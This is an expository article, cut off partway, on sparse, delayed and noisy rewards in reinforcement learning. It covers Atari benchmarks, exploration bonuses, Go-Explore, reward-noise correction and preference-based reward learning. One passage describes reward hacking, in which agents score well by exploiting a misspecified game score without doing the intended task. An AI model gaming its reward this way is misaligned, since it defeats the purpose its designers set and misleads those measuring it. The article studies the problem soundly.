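# Sparse-reward reinforcement learning and exploration with rewards learned from preferences

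## What are sparse and noisy rewards?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error from a number called the reward. The program acts, receives the reward, and adjusts to make actions that led to high reward more likely. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) lists playing real-time strategy games and steering stratospheric balloons among the tasks such programs have mastered.

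All of this depends on a reward that arrives reasonably often and measures the right thing. Many tasks lack such a reward. A *sparse* reward is zero at almost every step, so the program can go a long time without any sign of whether it is doing well. A *noisy* reward differs from the reward the task defines (the *true reward*) because of random or systematic error. One proposed remedy for both is to learn a new reward from judgements about which of two pieces of behaviour is better.

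### The basic terms, on a short cliff

*Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) uses a toy task called the blind cliff walk. Five positions, numbered 0 to 4, lie in a row along a cliff. The player starts at 0 and has two moves. At each position, one move leads safely to the next position and the other leads over the edge, and nothing learned at one position helps at the next. The reward is 1 for reaching position 4 and 0 for everything else.

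The *agent* is the program that plays. Its *state* is its situation at a given moment, which here is its position, and an *action* is a move it can make. A *policy* is the agent's rule for acting, and gives the probability of each action in each state. Tossing a coin at every position is a poor policy because the agent gets across only once in sixteen tries on average (four safe moves in a row, each with probability one half). An *episode* is one complete run. Here it ends when the agent falls or reaches position 4, and the agent then starts again.

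The agent's goal is to maximise the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come, in which later rewards count for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, is the *discount factor*. On the safe route, the reward is one move away from position 3, so with γ = 0.9 the return is 1 from position 3, 0.9 from position 2, 0.81 from position 1 and 0.729 from the start.

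The discount factor can change which behaviour is best. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a fork where one branch gives an immediate reward of 10 and the other leads to a reward of 200 four steps later. With γ = 0.4, the later reward is worth only 5.12 at the fork, so the agent should take the 10. With γ = 0.5, it is worth 12.50, so the agent should go for the 200. In one of their experiments, an agent collected 40 rewards scattered over a grid. The best discount factor corresponded to looking about 16 steps ahead when the rewards lay in tight clusters, and about 32 when they lay further apart. The best horizon was also longer when there were fewer rewards.

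### How reward becomes behaviour

Value-based methods learn what each action is worth. They keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting well from then on, and the policy is mostly to pick the action with the highest estimate. After each move the method nudges the estimate toward

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. On the cliff, the first successful crossing raises the value of the safe move at position 3 toward 1. A later visit to position 2 raises the safe move there toward 0.9, and in this way the reward works back to the start. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced DQN (deep Q-network), which makes these estimates with a neural network because a video game has far too many states to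 list. DQN also stores past moves and trains on random samples from the store, since consecutive moments of play resemble each other too closely to make good training data.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, changing the network after the agent plays so that actions followed by a high return become more probable. Returns vary a lot between episodes, so most versions first subtract the state's average return. The difference is the action's *advantage*. For the coin-tossing agent at position 3, the average return is 0.5, so the safe move has an advantage of 0.5 and the fall has an advantage of −0.5. In an actor-critic method, the actor is the policy and the critic is the estimate of average return. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran many actor-critic learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the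 game, and called the method A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic). The review *Deep Reinforcement Learning and Transportation Research* (2020) describes A2C as its synchronous variant.

PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a policy-gradient method with a brake. Without some constraint, according to *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), maximising this kind of objective leads to an excessively large change of policy in one update. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) gives PPO's objective, in slightly different letters, as

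$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho\,\hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,\hat{A}\right)\right].$$

Here Â is the estimated advantage, ρ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and c is a constant that sets how far ρ can move from 1 before the objective stops improving. If an action turned out well, raising its probability improves the objective only until ρ reaches 1 + c.

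Both families learn only from what the agent has tried, so they need a way to make it try different actions. DQN uses *epsilon-greedy* exploration: with probability ε (epsilon) the agent takes a random action, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value. In the 2013 experiments, ε fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and stayed there. On the cliff, random actions can make an agent fall even after it has learned the whole route. If it acts at random one time in ten, it makes a wrong move 5% of the time and falls in nearly one episode in five. A3C explores by sampling actions from the policy's probabilities, and an extra term in the objective discourages the policy from becoming certain too early.

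### Sparse, delayed, noisy and misspecified rewards

In the DQN paper, Mnih and colleagues describe the reward signal as "frequently sparse, noisy and delayed". These three problems are easy to confuse with each other and with a fourth, a reward that measures the wrong thing. Distinguishing them matters because a remedy for one may not help with another.

Sparsity concerns how often a reward appears. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) measures it as the fraction of a task's possible state transitions that give more than the usual reward, which is normally zero. A task is sparse if this fraction, its reward density, is above zero but far below one. The five-position cliff has eight transitions, one of which gives a reward, so its reward density is 1/8. A cliff of 101 positions has a density of 1/200. The definition sets no threshold, so we can use it to tell which of two tasks is sparser but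 not where sparsity begins.

A task with sparse rewards is not necessarily hard, as *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* also argues. In the Atari game Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only on reaching the other side. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) classes it as a hard game with sparse reward. In that paper's runs, DQN averaged 30.59 points and A3C averaged zero, so the difficulty depended heavily on the learner. Similarly, *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) reports that in three tasks with equally rare rewards, the same exploration bonus (extra reward for reaching something new) affected the differences between network architectures in a different way in each task. Counting rewards is a useful start, but it doesn't capture what the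 agent has to do or remember to reach them.

A reward is delayed when it arrives some time after the action that earned it. Suppose an agent on the cliff earned one point for every safe move but received the total only when the episode ended. An agent that fell after two safe moves would receive 2. Failed runs would then provide some information, unlike on the original cliff, but the agent could not tell from the total which moves had earned it. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) uses "delayed" only for rewards given at the very end of an episode, and "sparse" for rewards that arrive later than the action but before the end. The more common definition of "sparse" is based on how often rewards arrive, so by that definition a long game that gives a reward only at the end is both sparse and delayed.

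A reward signal is noisy when it is sometimes wrong. Suppose the cliff has a faulty scoreboard that gives a reward after one fall in ten. The task is still to reach position 4, and the true reward for doing so is still 1, but the agent now learns from the scoreboard. Errors cancel out over enough episodes if they are too high as often as too low, but this scoreboard's errors do not cancel because they always make falling look better than it is.

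A misspecified reward reaches the agent exactly as written, but the designer made a mistake in writing it. In early tests in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012), doing nothing scored best on Tennis, because an agent that does not play loses no points. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) warn of agents that get stuck collecting small rewards in a loop and ignore what a human player would consider the point of the game. The 2016 list by Bellemare and colleagues has eight games, including Seaquest and Kung-Fu Master, in which simple exploration can maximise the score without meeting the game's stated objective. This is generally called *reward hacking*, which means scoring highly on the reward used in training while doing badly on the intended task. If an experiment uses the game score as the true reward,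 such an agent will count as a success.

### The Atari benchmark

Much of the research on these problems uses old video games. The Arcade Learning Environment, which Bellemare and colleagues presented in 2012, lets one agent play many games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The agent sees a screen 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and chooses among 18 actions (nine joystick positions, each with or without the button). The reward is usually the change in the game's score from one frame to the next, and an episode ends when the game does. The games appeal to researchers partly because other people designed them for other purposes, so researchers cannot have shaped them to suit their own methods.

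The console draws 60 frames a second, but an agent usually picks an action every fourth or fifth frame and repeats it in between. Papers therefore report experience in frames or in agent steps. At four frames per action, 200 million frames are 50 million agent steps, or about 39 days of continuous play.

Scores vary enormously between games, so DQN uses *reward clipping*. During training, every positive reward becomes 1, every negative reward becomes −1, and zero stays the same. This allows one learning rate to work for many games. However, Mnih and colleagues acknowledge that the agent cannot tell a large reward from a small one, so even an ordinary Atari agent trains on something slightly different from the true reward. Lintunen and Machado avoid clipping and compress the estimated returns with a function that grows roughly like a square root, which shrinks large values but keeps their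 order.

Comparing scores across papers can also be misleading. The original console has no randomness, so an agent can do well by memorising one long sequence of moves. Machado and colleagues recommend *sticky actions*, where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of using the new one. Salimans and Chen trained an agent that scored 74,500 on Montezuma's Revenge, but the same agent averaged 10,000 when each action had a one-in-four chance of being a repeat.

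Atari is convenient for research on learned rewards because the score is known. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) hide the score from the agent during training, then use it to measure how well the agent plays. This check isn't available for a task where nobody can write down a reward. The score also lets a program replace the human judge by choosing whichever piece of behaviour earned more true reward. These *synthetic labels* are easy enough to produce for a large number of runs, but they don't include the mistakes a tired person would make.

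### Pong and Montezuma's Revenge

In Pong, every rally ends in a reward of 1 or −1, and a game lasts until one side has 21 points. Even a player that loses nearly every rally gets at least 21 rewards per episode, each soon after the miss that caused it.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves through a series of rooms full of traps. The first reward is a key in the first room. To get it, the agent has to go down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull, and climb a third ladder. Salimans and Chen report that uniformly random actions produce a reward about once every half a million steps.

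In the 2016 paper, Bellemare and colleagues trained DQN and A3C agents for 200 million frames on a version of the benchmark with randomly repeated actions. On Pong, where a perfect score is 21, DQN averaged 15.10 and A3C averaged 18.21. On Montezuma's Revenge, DQN averaged 0.02 and A3C averaged 0.06. After 50 million frames, a DQN agent without an exploration bonus had entered two of the 24 rooms on the game's first level. The reward in Montezuma's Revenge is accurate, but these agents almost never receive it.

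Montezuma's Revenge is the standard example of a *hard-exploration game*, one in which random play almost never reaches a reward. Later agents have done far better on it. One that scored 74,500 began its training episodes near the end of a recorded human game, then moved the starting point back towards the beginning. Lintunen and Machado still include Montezuma's Revenge among ten Atari games on which progress has historically been slow, and they report some of their largest gains on it and Private Eye.

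An agent can also learn from comparisons. A person, or a program standing in for one, compares two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one or rates them equal. In the experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, a clip lasts 25 agent steps, about 1.7 seconds. A network trained on many such judgements then predicts a reward for each moment of play, including moments when the game gives no reward. The learned reward can replace the true reward or add to it, and preferences can also help decide where the agent explores next. This approach might struggle in Montezuma's Revenge, because a person can prefer clips in which the agent gets closer to the key only if the agent sometimes does so.

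## Why do sparse or noisy rewards stop an agent from learning?

When rewards are sparse, an agent can act for a very long time without getting any feedback to learn from. Noisy rewards give it plenty of feedback, but much of that feedback is wrong.

### Before the first reward

For example, an agent might have to get through a corridor with 20 junctions, turning left or right at each one. Only one turn is correct, and a wrong turn ends the attempt and returns the agent to the start. The reward is 1 at the far end and 0 everywhere else. This is the blind cliff walk with 20 moves instead of four, and an agent that turns at random gets through once in 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 attempts on average. Half of the attempts end at the first junction and the average attempt lasts only about two moves, so the first reward takes about two million moves. Each extra junction doubles the number of attempts,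 so with 30 junctions an agent turning at random would succeed about once in a billion attempts.

A policy-gradient method changes the policy after an attempt in proportion to

$$\sum_t R_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Here θ (theta) is the set of adjustable numbers in the policy network, and the gradient term is the direction to change them to make the chosen action more probable. The return R multiplies that change. In a failed attempt every return is zero, so the whole sum is zero and the policy stays the same, whether the attempt failed at junction 1 or junction 20.

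Subtracting a critic's estimate of the state's average return doesn't help, because a critic trained only on zero returns learns to predict zero. Early in training, the critic's random starting weights produce non-zero predictions that move the policy a little, but in directions unrelated to the goal.

The gradient averaged over all possible attempts is tiny but not zero. If the policy has one adjustable number per junction and starts at even odds, the average gradient points towards the correct turn at every junction, with a size of 2<sup>−21</sup>, or about 0.0000005. But the agent learns from individual attempts, and about a million of them give a gradient of exactly zero for each one that gives a gradient of useful size.

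Value-based methods have the same problem. Their target for each estimate is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. If all rewards are zero and all estimates start at zero, every target is also zero. If the estimates start at random values instead, the updates gradually pull them towards zero.

The same thing happens in more realistic tasks. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) simulated a robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, with a reward only for a correct placement. They trained PPO on this task for a billion frames, and it never found a reward.

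An agent that remembered each wrong turn and never repeated it would get through the corridor in at most 21 attempts, since there are only 20 wrong turns to rule out. The agent can observe that a wrong turn takes it back to the start, but the methods above learn from reward, and the reward is zero for right and wrong turns alike.

### After the first reward: credit assignment

When a reward does arrive, the agent has to work out which of its earlier actions earned it. Researchers call this *credit assignment*.

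A policy-gradient method makes all 20 moves of the successful attempt more probable. Suppose one update raises the probability of each correct turn from 50% to 60%, which would be a large step. The agent then gets through the whole corridor with probability 0.6<sup>20</sup>, or about once in 27,000 attempts. Even at 90% per junction, it gets through only about one time in eight.

Every move in the corridor was necessary, but an agent that reaches the key in Montezuma's Revenge by chance has also made many pointless moves, and the update makes those more probable too. Over many successes, the useful moves recur and the pointless ones average out, but a sparse reward provides few successes to average over.

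Value-based methods pass the reward backwards instead. After the first success, only the correct turn at junction 20 has a higher value. If the agent learns only from its latest move, it has to make the correct turn at junction 19 again to update the value there, which takes 2<sup>19</sup> = 524,288 attempts on average with random play. Junction 18 then takes another 262,144, and so on, so it takes about another million attempts for the reward to reach the start.

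Storing past moves and training on them again, as DQN does, avoids most of this repetition. But learning is still slow when rewards are very rare, because a uniform sample from two million stored moves seldom includes the one that earned the reward. Lintunen and Machado's agent, Wayfarer, uses two common improvements. It samples stored moves by priority instead of uniformly, and its targets add up the rewards from several consecutive moves, so one update can carry a reward back several steps.

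Discounting also weakens the signal. At the start of the corridor, a reward at the end is worth 0.9<sup>19</sup>, or about 0.14, with γ = 0.9, and about 0.83 with γ = 0.99. Samiei and colleagues treat 1/(1 − γ) as the agent's effective horizon, the number of steps it looks ahead, which is 10 for the first value and 100 for the second. In their four-room task, where a large reward disappears after a time limit, the best horizon was 128 steps.

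Another approach is to have the agent make fewer decisions. Wayfarer learns *options*, which are skills that the agent can choose as single actions. It first learns features of the screen that change slowly as the agent moves, then trains one skill to increase each feature and another to decrease it. Neither step requires a reward from the game. Reaching the first key in Montezuma's Revenge takes about 70 ordinary decisions, but only a handful with these skills. If the corridor agent had to choose between two skills at each of four stages, it would succeed by chance once in 16 attempts on average.

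On the ten difficult Atari games tested, learning options raised Wayfarer's median score by a factor of 2.51 after 100 million frames and its mean by a factor of 1.21. Lintunen and Machado also tested a version that used the skills only for exploration and never learned what each skill was worth. It did about as well on the games that are hardest to explore, but worse overall. This is some evidence that the skills help with credit assignment as well as exploration, although Lintunen and Machado call their evidence on the separate benefits anecdotal.

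### When most rewards are false

Suppose that one step in 10,000 earns a true reward of 1, and that a faulty signal also gives a reward of 1 on 1% of the other steps. In a million steps, the agent receives 100 true rewards and about 10,000 false ones, so only about 1% of its rewards are true.

The harm depends on where the false rewards fall. If they are equally likely on every unrewarded step, they raise the average reward of those steps to 0.01, while the truly rewarded step still averages 1. The agent can still find that step, but it needs much more data. Suppose we want to distinguish a policy from one that finds twice as many true rewards, and we require a difference of two standard deviations. This takes about 120,000 steps with each policy without the false rewards, and about 8 million with them.

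Zero-mean noise, whose errors cancel out on average, also slows learning, though not always. In *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025) report that PPO averaged 2,122.6 on a simulated hopping robot with clean rewards and 2,699.2 with zero-mean noise added. They suggest that mild noise helps PPO explore on this task.

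Even a small error in the reward can change which policy is best if it has the same nonzero average everywhere. Suppose that reaching the goal ends the episode and that the error averages 0.01 per step. An agent that avoids the goal forever then collects a discounted total of 0.01/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 this is 1, the same as the reward for reaching the goal. With γ = 0.999 it is 10, so the best policy for the observed reward is never to reach the goal.

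State-dependent errors can also change which policy is best, even when ending the episode early or late makes no difference. Go back to the corridor, and suppose the faulty signal gives a reward after one in ten wrong turns at the first junction and nowhere else. An agent that plays perfectly earns one reward every 20 moves. An agent that takes the wrong turn at the first junction over and over earns one every ten moves. Collecting more data won't fix this. The agent's estimates become more accurate, but they are estimates of the wrong reward. (Mistakes in preference labels can also be random or systematic.)

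Any method for correcting a corrupted reward has to assume something about how the reward was corrupted. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020) cites an earlier proof that, without such an assumption, any agent can be misled.

### Correcting rewards with a confusion matrix

Wang and colleagues assume that the reward takes a limited number of values, and that noise turns each value into another with a fixed probability. They put these probabilities in a *confusion matrix*, C, where the entry in row j and column k is the probability that the agent observes reward value k when the true reward is value j.

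With two reward values, r₊ and r₋, we need just two error rates. Let e₊ be the probability that r₊ shows up as r₋, and e₋ the probability that r₋ shows up as r₊. The idea is to replace each observed reward with a *surrogate reward*, chosen so that its average equals the true reward. If the agent uses a in place of an observed r₊, and b in place of an observed r₋, this requires

$$(1-e_+)\,a + e_+\,b = r_+ \quad\text{and}\quad e_-\,a + (1-e_-)\,b = r_-.$$

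Solving these two equations gives

$$a = \frac{(1-e_-)\,r_+ - e_+\,r_-}{1-e_+-e_-}, \qquad b = \frac{(1-e_+)\,r_- - e_-\,r_+}{1-e_+-e_-}.$$

In the example with 1% false rewards, r₊ = 1, r₋ = 0, e₊ = 0 and e₋ = 0.01. An observed reward of 1 stays at 1, and an observed 0 becomes about −0.0101. On steps with no true reward, the false 1s and the small penalties cancel out on average, so the agent no longer gains by avoiding the goal. With more than two possible reward values, the same reasoning gives the surrogate rewards C<sup>−1</sup>R, where R is the list of those values.

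The correction makes the rewards more variable. If both error rates are 0.3, the surrogate rewards are 1.75 and −0.75 instead of 1 and 0. At 0.45 they are 5.5 and −4.5. At 0.5 the formula is undefined, because the observed reward no longer depends on the true one. Wang and colleagues prove that a version of Q-learning needs at most on the order of 1/det(C)² times as many samples as it would with clean rewards. With two possible reward values, det(C) is 1 − e₊ − e₋, so this factor is about 6 when both error rates are 0.3 and 100 when both are 0.45.

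If the error rates are unknown, the agent has to estimate them. For each state-action pair, it treats the most frequently observed reward as the true one and counts how often other values appear. This requires repeated visits to the same state, which are rare when the state is an image. For Atari, the experimenters treated neighbouring frames as the same state.

The table compares two ways of training PPO on five Atari games with corrupted rewards. One uses the corrupted rewards without correction, and the other uses surrogate rewards, with error rates the agent estimated itself.

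| Game | 10% noise, uncorrected | 10% noise, surrogate | 30% noise, uncorrected | 30% noise, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,835 | 2,844 | 538 | 1,543 |
| Carnival | 1,239 | 5,515 | 920 | 4,094 |
| Phoenix | 4,609 | 5,669 | 2,600 | 2,589 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,709 | 2,295 | 1,110 | 1,591 |
| Seaquest | 849 | 2,334 | 409 | 262 |

Wang and colleagues report that average scores improved by 84.6% at 10% noise and 80.8% at 30%, but the results varied widely between games. At 30% noise, Carnival accounted for about 70% of the total gain, while Phoenix didn't improve and Seaquest got worse. Even when the true error rates were known, the score on Alien fell to 1,737 at 10% noise. Each result comes from about three training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

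A smaller experiment shows why averaging noisy rewards alone isn't enough. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart and earns 1 for each step, up to 200. The experimenters changed some of these rewards to −1. Smoothing the rewards over 100 steps reduced their variance but left the bias, and the agents generally failed to find the best policy. At the noise level the paper labels 0.7, DQN averaged 189.3 with surrogate rewards and 17.2 without correction.

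The confusion matrix assumes the same error rates in every state. It can correct a signal that gives false rewards everywhere, but it cannot represent a fault that occurs only at the first junction of the corridor.

### A reward critic that looks at the state

Chen and colleagues train a network to predict the observed reward from the state, action and next state. Their *distributional reward critic* divides the range of possible rewards into intervals and estimates how likely the observed reward is to fall in each one. The agent then trains on rewards shifted into the most likely interval. This assumes that the true reward is the most common observation in any given situation. The method could in principle handle the fault in the corridor, because nine out of ten wrong turns at the first junction still give a reward of zero. The experiments didn't test this kind of fault, because the probability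 of an error depended only on the true reward.

The tests covered four simulated robot tasks, three numbers of intervals and four noise levels, for 48 settings in total. The method achieved the best result, or came within 5% of it, in 44 settings, compared with 11 for the best earlier method. A more general version, which also works out the number of intervals and the range of rewards during training, did equally well. The tasks give some reward at nearly every step, and none are Atari games.

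When a critic is trained to predict intervals with an ordinary classification loss, all wrong intervals are penalised equally, so it tends to predict the most common interval and ignore rare high rewards. Chen and colleagues give more weight to predictions that are further off. On a simulated running robot, this raised the average score from 851.5 to 2,127.3.

However, the general version sets its reward range using the 1st and 99th percentiles of recent rewards to exclude outliers, and a true reward that arrives once in 10,000 steps would count as an outlier. The method therefore seems poorly suited to a task like Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, though it seems well suited to frequent, noisy rewards.

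### Rewarding what is new

Correcting errors is no use to an agent that has received no rewards. One alternative is to give it extra reward for exploring. The agent then trains on

$$r_t = r^{e}_t + \beta\, r^{i}_t,$$

where the first term is the reward from the task, the second is the exploration bonus, and β (beta) sets the weight of the bonus.

The simplest bonus is based on visit counts, and a common choice is 1/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of times the agent has been in state s. Random play reaches junction 11 of the corridor only once in 1,024 attempts, so the bonus there is much larger than at the start. The agent learns the way to junction 11, which is one correct turn from junction 12. According to *RLeXplore* (2024), a software library for exploration methods, counting performs close to optimally when the number of states is finite, but it doesn't scale well to tasks with very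 many states. In a video game, nearly every screen is slightly different, so nearly every count would be zero or one.

Bellemare and colleagues got round this in 2016 with *pseudo-counts*. They train a model that gives each screen a probability based on the screens seen so far. If the model behaved like a table of counts, a state seen N times in n steps would have probability ψ = N/n (ψ is the Greek letter psi), and seeing it once more would raise this to ψ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving for N gives the formula in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022):

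$$\hat{N} = \frac{\psi\,(1-\psi')}{\psi'-\psi}.$$

For example, a state seen 3 times in 10 has ψ = 0.3 and ψ′ = 4/11, and the formula gives exactly 3. The formula is useful because it also works for a model that generalises across similar states. A new screen that closely resembles familiar ones gets a high pseudo-count and therefore a small bonus.

*Random network distillation* (RND) computes the bonus without a probability model. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) start with a neural network with fixed random weights. They train a second network to reproduce its output on the screens the agent sees, and use the second network's error as the bonus. The error is small on familiar screens, because the second network has trained on many like them, and larger on unfamiliar ones. According to Burda and colleagues, RND was the first method to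 beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge without using demonstrations or reading the game's internal state.

This kind of bonus rewards novelty, whether or not the new state is useful for the task. It can also fail to lead the agent to new states. In the robot-shelf task, Ecoffet and colleagues gave an agent a count-based bonus, and after a billion frames it hadn't found any reward. The bonus encouraged the arm to touch the object, but the agent never learned to grasp it reliably.

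### Returning before exploring

Ecoffet and colleagues attribute such failures to two problems. In *detachment*, the agent loses track of promising places it has already found. It may leave a half-explored passage for another one, for instance, and forget how to get back. In *derailment*, the agent's own random actions prevent it from returning to a place it knows. Suppose an agent knows every turn of a route with 70 binary choices but acts at random one time in ten. It makes a wrong choice 5% of the time, so it completes the route only about once in 36 attempts.

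Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places the agent has reached. It repeatedly picks a place from the archive, returns to it by restoring a saved game state, and explores from there with random actions. To limit the size of the archive, it shrinks each screen to a coarse image and treats screens with the same coarse image as the same place. It adds new places to the archive and replaces the route to a known place when it finds a better one.

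This search produces a sequence of moves rather than a policy, and the sequence may fail if the game behaves differently. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore train a policy in a second stage, using Salimans and Chen's backward method with runs from the search instead of a recorded human game. On Montezuma's Revenge, the resulting policies averaged 43,791 points. When the archive also used the agent's position, room, level and keys, the average rose to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million.

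*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) replaces the archive with a population of game copies that run in parallel. Each copy picks a random action and mostly repeats it for a few steps. The winner is the copy with the highest score or, in a tie, the tied copy whose screen has the highest RND error. Copies in which the player has died restart from the winner's position, and from time to time every copy in a group does. When the experimenters stopped using the RND error to choose winners, exploration failed.

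After a second stage like Go-Explore's, the policies averaged 196,312 points on Montezuma's Revenge, and the averages of the ten runs ranged from 130,501 to 263,111. This appears to be the highest published average achieved without game-specific knowledge, although the experimenters added one special rule to stop the search from exploiting a newly discovered bug in the game.

The table below puts these scores in context. Its first few scores come from a comparison in *Go-Explore* (2019), an earlier paper on that method, and the others come from Ecoffet and colleagues and from Mhammedi and Cohan. MEME and BYOL-Hindsight are recent methods that use exploration bonuses.

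| Player | Average score on Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|
| DQN | 0 |
| A3C | 67 |
| DQN with pseudo-counts | 3,705 |
| Average human | 4,753 |
| RND | 8,152 |
| MEME | 9,429 |
| BYOL-Hindsight | about 14,517 |
| Go-Explore, no game-specific knowledge | 43,791 |
| Mhammedi and Cohan's method | 196,312 |
| Human record | 1.2 million |
| Go-Explore, with game-specific knowledge | 1,731,645 |

These scores are not strictly comparable because the amount of training and the test conditions differ. For example, A3C scored 67 here but 0.06 in the 2016 experiments with randomly repeated actions.

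The methods with the highest scores differ from the others mainly in that they can restore a saved state of the game. This is easy in a simulator but often impractical with a physical robot. Restoring a state also removes much of the difficulty, since the agent doesn't have to find its way back to the edge of what it has explored. Wayfarer, which plays a single copy of the game from the start like an ordinary player, beats the other agents in its comparison on Montezuma's Revenge but doesn't beat the human reference score.

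An agent can also learn more from attempts that earn no reward. In contrastive reinforcement learning, the agent learns to tell whether a move belongs to a path that leads to a particular goal. The Decoder's *RL agents go from face-planting to parkour* describes an experiment that used this method with networks of up to 1,024 layers. A simulated humanoid failed to get through a maze when its network had four layers, but learned to do so with 64. The method beat other goal-based methods on eight of ten simulated tasks.

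### Why random images attract curious agents

Many exploration bonuses are based on surprise. The agent trains a model to predict what it will see next and receives a bonus when the prediction is wrong. In most places the model improves with practice, so the bonus shrinks and the agent moves on.

This goes wrong if the agent finds something that nobody could predict. The standard example, known as the *noisy-TV problem*, is a television showing static. The model can never learn to predict the next frame, so its error stays high and the agent keeps collecting the bonus for as long as it watches. As with the faulty signal at the first junction of the corridor, the agent receives a false reward in one place and learns to stay there.

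The problem comes from confusing two kinds of uncertainty. The agent can reduce *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, by exploring, but *aleatoric* uncertainty remains because it comes from randomness in the environment. Prediction error includes both. Counting has a similar weakness, because each frame of static is new to the agent. RND doesn't predict the next screen, but Mhammedi and Cohan acknowledge that it can still treat random screens as new for a long time.

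Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, reward the agent for improvements in its model instead of for the model's errors. They call this Learning Progress Monitoring. One network predicts the next screen. A second network predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The bonus is

$$r^{i}_t = (\text{expected log error before the update}) - (\text{log error now}).$$

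Suppose an update reduces the model's error in a new hallway from 0.8 to 0.5. The bonus there is ln 0.8 − ln 0.5, or about 0.47. In front of the television, the error is the same before and after the update, so the bonus is about zero even though the error is large.

Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that directly comparing the current model's error with that of a saved older copy can give a negative bonus even when the agent has learned something. Using the expected earlier error avoids this. Under the same assumptions, the bonus is then zero only if the model has learned nothing.

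The Atari test added two actions that do nothing in the game. In the noisy version, choosing one of these actions replaced the screen with a random photograph, so the agent could produce unpredictable images at any time. Each method ran with 128 random seeds, and the proposed method did best in four of six comparisons, counting the ordinary and noisy versions of each game separately. When the photographs were added, its score fell by 3.9% on Space Invaders and 4.7% on Up'n Down, and rose by 0.3% on Ms. Pac-Man. The method that scored best on ordinary Space Invaders lost 100% of its score in the noisy version.

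The new bonus isn't always the best choice when there is no noise. In another experiment, Hou and colleagues measured the share of states each agent explored in a simple driving task. Without noise, their method covered 76.5%, while a method based on disagreement between several models covered 91.2%. With noise, their method covered 67.0% and the disagreement method covered 61.0%.

They also tried the method on Montezuma's Revenge without the photographs. It began to earn rewards within 20 million steps, compared with about 50 million for RND. That run tests sparse rewards and the Atari experiment tests random images, but neither includes errors in the game's own reward. The method would not correct such errors because it changes only the exploration bonus.

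## How is a reward learned from preferences, and why might it be easier to learn from?

Preference learning builds a new reward from comparisons of clips. A network called the *reward model* predicts this reward, and the agent trains on its output, the *learned reward*. If the learned reward rises as the agent nears the goal, the agent gets feedback long before it arrives. But the agent may learn to do the wrong thing if the learned reward rises for some other reason.

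### The training loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots with the following loop.

1. The agent acts, using its current policy.
2. A program takes clips of one to two seconds from the recorded play and arranges them in pairs.
3. A person watches each pair and picks the better clip, calls the two equally good, or says that they are impossible to compare. The program discards pairs of the last kind.
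4. The reward model trains on all the labels collected so far.
5. The agent trains on the learned reward with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which for Atari was A2C.
6. The agent acts again with its improved policy, and the loop continues with new clips.

The steps overlap, so the agent doesn't wait for labels. Most of the judges were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, and they spent three to five seconds on an average pair. The judges saw less than 1% of the agent's play, while the reward model supplied a reward for all of it.

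Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. They chose the clip length by timing the judges. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening. With longer clips, judging time grew in proportion to clip length, and the researchers aimed for the shortest clips for which this was true.

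The loop has to repeat because the agent's behaviour changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the start of training, the reward model captured just part of the true reward. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to win any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had learned little from the early clips about the situations the trained agent later reached.

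### From labels to a reward

A label applies to a whole clip, but the agent needs a reward at every step. The reward model therefore predicts a reward for each step, and the sum over the clip determines how likely the clip is to win a comparison. If S₁ and S₂ are the sums for two clips, the *Bradley–Terry model* gives the probability that the judge prefers clip 1 as

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1} + e^{S_2}}.$$

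Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the probability that one beats the other.

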